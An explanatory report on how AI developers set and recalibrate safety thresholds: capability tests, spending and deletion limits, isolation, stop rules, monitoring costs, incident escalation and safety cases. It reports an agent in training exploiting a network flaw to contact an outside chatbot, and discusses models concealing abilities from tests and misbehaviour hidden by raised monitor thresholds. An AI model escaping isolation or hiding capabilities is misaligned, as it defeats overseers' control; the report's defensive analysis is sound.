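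Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's policy scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk the company would accept, and most scored near zero on looking for unknown risks. The policies concentrate on well-known dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A company can set a capability threshold without a past incident, but only for a danger that someone has thought of. The scores cover only written commitments, which may differ from what companies do.

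### When a test misses an ability

A capability test can find nothing because the model lacks the ability, because the testers failed to bring it out, or because the model concealed it. Jackson and colleagues propose accounting for this uncertainty with a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities in which each quantity has a probability that depends on the ones feeding into it. When analysts get evidence about one quantity, they can update the others. Jackson and colleagues apply this to phishing, where the quantities include how convincing the messages are, how well they target each victim, how many an attacker can send and how well defences work.

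A very small network shows how this affects a threshold. Suppose a company thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its new model can run phishing campaigns by itself. Its test finds this ability 80 percent of the time when it is present and wrongly reports it 10 percent of the time when it is absent. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the model has the ability falls to

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.2}{0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.9} \approx 0.087.$$

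Suppose also that the chance of a major campaign within a year is 20 percent if the model has the ability and 2 percent if it doesn't. The overall risk after a clean test is then $0.087 \times 0.2 + 0.913 \times 0.02$, or about 3.6 percent. The table shows the same calculation for a weaker test.

| Result | Test finds the ability 80% of the time | Test finds the ability 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
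| Ability found | 16% | 13% |
| Nothing found | 3.6% | 6.0% |

If the company will accept a risk of up to 5 percent, a clean result is enough for release with the better test but not with the weaker one. If it looked only at the result, it would treat the two cases alike.

The company has guessed the 30 percent, the 20 percent and probably the 80 percent as well, and a network can't make these numbers more accurate. But outsiders can use it to see which guess the decision depends on and challenge it, and the company can replace that guess when better evidence arrives. Jackson and colleagues do not propose a definitive threshold. Stelling and colleagues build in a safety margin because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly.

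### Limits on what an agent can do

A limit on consequences works even if every monitor fails. Suppose an agent can spend at most $r$ dollars a minute and $B$ dollars a day. If staff need $T$ minutes to notice a problem and stop it on the same day, then

$$\text{loss} \le \min(B,\ rT).$$

With limits of $20 a minute and $5,000 a day, an agent can spend at most $1,200 if staff stop it after an hour, and $5,000 a day if nobody notices. A thousand such agents could together spend $5 million a day, so the company also needs a limit on total spending. A firm limit also makes a cost-based alarm threshold more reliable, because the company no longer has to guess the largest possible loss.

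Ordinary work can supply the level. Suppose a company has records of $n$ honest sessions and sets the limit at the largest number of deletions in any of them. If the next honest session comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $n+1$, so the chance that it exceeds the limit is at most

$$\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

After 10,000 honest sessions, the limit would needlessly stop about one session in 10,000, or one every 100 days at 100 sessions a day. This calculation holds whatever the shape of the tail and needs no record of a failure, but it does not show that the limit is low enough to be safe. One honest job that deleted a million old records would raise the limit to a million for every agent, so the company should set separate limits for different kinds of work.

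Making actions reversible also limits losses. If an agent's deletions go into a holding area for 30 days, the company can undo them as long as somebody notices in that time and the agent can't empty the holding area. Sent emails, published code and stolen data can't be undone this way. Limits on quantity don't help much with them either, since an agent can leak a whole customer list in one message that costs nothing to send. To prevent those harms, a company has to restrict what the agent can reach.

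Isolation from the internet is the strictest restriction of this kind, and OpenAI adopted it for frontier training after the summer's incidents. The isolation still failed on 20 September, when an agent in training used a flaw in the environment's network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers. It also requires that the compromise of one workload or service not by itself open a route to the internet.

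A company can also restrict who has access to a model. OpenAI planned to offer Astra's most advanced cyber features only to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). This means fewer people can misuse the model, but it doesn't limit the damage from a single failure.

These limits make agents less useful. OpenAI reports that its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a significant number of Astra workloads had yet to meet them on 18 August. The company moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. Some uses also can't be isolated. 日本時事新聞 reports that when OpenAI's staff begin to use a new model in their own work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack and source code. At that stage, OpenAI relies less on isolation and more on monitoring and the model's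 good behaviour.

### Stopping when nobody can rule out harm

OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its most severe alerts requires staff to pause the activity unless they can show that the alert is false. Normally, an agent keeps running until somebody finds a good reason to stop it. If the rule had covered the alert of 27 June 2026, the responders could not have let the agents carry on.

The rule limits delay, but the limit is longer than 30 minutes. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags a concern, so an agent might run for an hour before the teams have to act. Once they decide to stop it, OpenAI's *Control Room*, its central system for tracking and stopping research workloads, halts the model's output within 35 seconds, which is about 1 percent of the total time in that worst case.

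The September leak shows how much depends on the human decision to stop a job. The monitoring system detected the agent's messages within 15 minutes and a person began to look into them three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours, five times what the August rule allows for the most severe alerts. Under the arrangements OpenAI described in November, evidence that a model has reached the internet stops the job automatically, without anyone having to decide what the model meant to do.

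Control Room also stops the models if it goes down itself, so an attacker or an agent can't keep a job running by disabling it. But an ordinary software fault could halt all the research that depends on it. Control Room acts on the shared infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each researcher having written a working stop function.

Defaulting to a stop pauses more harmless jobs as false alarms become more common. Suppose a company gets 20 of the most severe alerts a month, 19 of them false, and its staff can prove 14 of those false in time. It would then pause five harmless jobs a month. If each pause is expensive, staff will be under pressure to accept weaker proof, which would gradually bring back the old rule.

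Monitoring everything is also expensive. OpenAI estimates that its system adds roughly 20 percent to the computing used to run the models it monitors, though the share varies a lot between workloads. At that rate, monitoring models that cost $10 million to run would cost about $2 million. Monitoring a random tenth of jobs would reduce that to about $200,000, but nine out of ten failures would have no chance of triggering an alarm.

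### Triggers for escalation

Companies and governments also need to decide which events to report to more senior people. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and applies them to ten documented incidents. Five led to escalation, two led to a lower-level alert, and three were discarded.

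Some of its triggers are unconditional. Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control over a model all lead to escalation, even if nobody has been hurt. The precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report any case of smallpox. A trigger like this makes sense when there is little time to intervene, the harm would be severe and irreversible, and the developer who sees the warning would not see the harm that followed.

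In this framework, even an unconditional trigger applies only after a check on whether AI was a cause of the incident. If it was not, the framework discards the incident. Evidence about causes can take weeks to collect, so a company that copied this design for its own alarms would do better to stop the activity first and determine the cause afterwards.

Another criterion adds up small events that share a root cause. At its peak, the Grok chatbot produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Any one of them might rate 2 or 3 on the framework's five-point severity scale, but Gomez and colleagues rate the whole pattern at 4 or 5, high enough to escalate. However, by the scale's descriptions, the images did not reach level 4 in any single category of harm, and the framework cannot combine level 3 harms from several categories.

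A company can apply the same idea to its agents. If each session tries to delete 50 records, a limit of 500 deletions across all sessions with the same instructions would stop the 11th session.

Gomez and colleagues find gaps in the laws that these two criteria would fill. The European Union's AI Act mostly relies on actual harm as its trigger, and neither it nor California's SB 53 has a working rule for adding up related incidents. The Act also uses terms such as "serious harm to a person's health" without giving developers a way to measure it. SB 53 defines catastrophe with numbers but sets them high, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so a breach that harmed 10,000 users less severely could fall below the threshold. The EU's rules for financial firms take a middle course. They set several measurable triggers, such as an effect on more than 10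 percent of users or 100,000 clients, and require firms to combine incidents with the same cause.

Some harms have no clear beginning or end. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. A trigger based on the presence of harm would always be on. Gomez and colleagues suggest escalating when the rate changes abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. But this treats the starting rate as normal. If 0.07 percent is already too high, a company that watches only for changes will not raise an alarm while the rate stays steady.

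The framework's designers chose and judged the ten incidents themselves. These incidents can show where the framework's criteria fail, but not how often those criteria would fail in practice.

### Recalibrating after a change

Each of these thresholds depends on the system it was set for. Under Stelling and colleagues' criteria, companies should keep checking that safeguards work throughout a model's life, because attackers' tools can improve even when the model stays the same. OpenAI promised in 2025 to reassess its safeguards when new evidence emerges. Sidhu and colleagues want monitoring records to include changes to an agent's tasks and permissions, which would let investigators see what was different when something went wrong. Such a change can matter as much as a new model, so either should prompt recalibration.

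A developer can measure a monitor's false-alarm rate without any past incidents by running the monitor on the new system's ordinary traffic. Recall is harder to measure because the new system has no recorded failures yet, so the developer has to rely on old incidents and simulations.

Raising a threshold to restore the old alarm rate can hide real misbehavior. Suppose a monitor with a threshold of 7 flagged 1 percent of the old model's sessions and flags 4 percent of the new model's. Raising the threshold to 8 brings the rate back to 1 percent. This is a reasonable correction if the new model merely writes longer answers that set off false alarms. But if half of the new alarms are real, the new model misbehaves far more than the old one, and the higher threshold hides this. Reading 100 of the new alarms before changing the threshold would be enough to tell which is happening.

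### What a smaller deployer can do

A small business that uses another company's model has few incidents to learn from, and usually can't inspect the model's internal activity or run serious capability tests. Limits on consequences suit it best because it controls its own accounts, budgets and backups. If it has records of 500 honest sessions, it could set a limit at the largest value recorded in any of them and expect to interrupt no more than about one honest session in 500.

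It can also choose a few events that always stop the agent, such as using a password nobody gave it, contacting an address outside an approved list, or touching backups or logs. These checks are simple, and a false alarm usually means someone forgot to update a list. If the business also wants a model-based monitor, it can save money by covering only sessions with powerful tools. If those sessions use a tenth of its computing, a monitor with an overhead like OpenAI's would add about 2 percent to the total bill.

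For capability thresholds, the business can use the developer's results. OpenAI publishes evaluations of its most advanced models in system cards. The business could decide in advance that when a new version has a higher danger rating, its agents start with read-only access and regain other permissions one at a time. It should also avoid automatic updates, which can change the model before anyone has checked the limits.

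METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* gives small companies that train their own models another option. Under this template, the developer starts with cheap, preliminary evaluations and adds stronger safeguards and tests for specific dangers only once the model passes a threshold of general ability. This saves money, but it relies on dangerous abilities arriving with general ones, and a small model trained for one specialised task might be an exception.

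### How safety cases treat unknown failures

A safety case can bring these safeguards together in one argument. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, tie that argument to a given context of use. If the context changes, even a good argument may no longer hold.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because AI systems become complex in new ways at each level of capability.

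*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, summarises the draft guidelines. Under them, monitors should have high recall on known kinds of misbehaviour, which a replay test can check. The guidelines set no similar target for unknown kinds, and it is hard to see how they could, since nobody can measure recall on failures without examples of them.

Other parts of the guidelines deal with unknown failures indirectly. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. Developers keep unalterable transcripts of the agents' activity, so investigators can later search them for a problem that nobody recognised at first. The company must also have a plan ready to pause every affected run at once if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw. That plan limits how long the company relies on an invalid safety case,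 but it takes effect only after someone discovers the problem.

To find such problems earlier, the guidelines call for continuous red-teaming and a "dissent report", in which another member of the team looks for flaws in the safety case and independently estimates the risk. The people responsible for the training run have to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The dissenter can ask for a pause without citing a past incident, on the grounds that the case doesn't explain why something could not happen. But the dissenter may share the team's blind spots, and works for a company that wants the run to go ahead.
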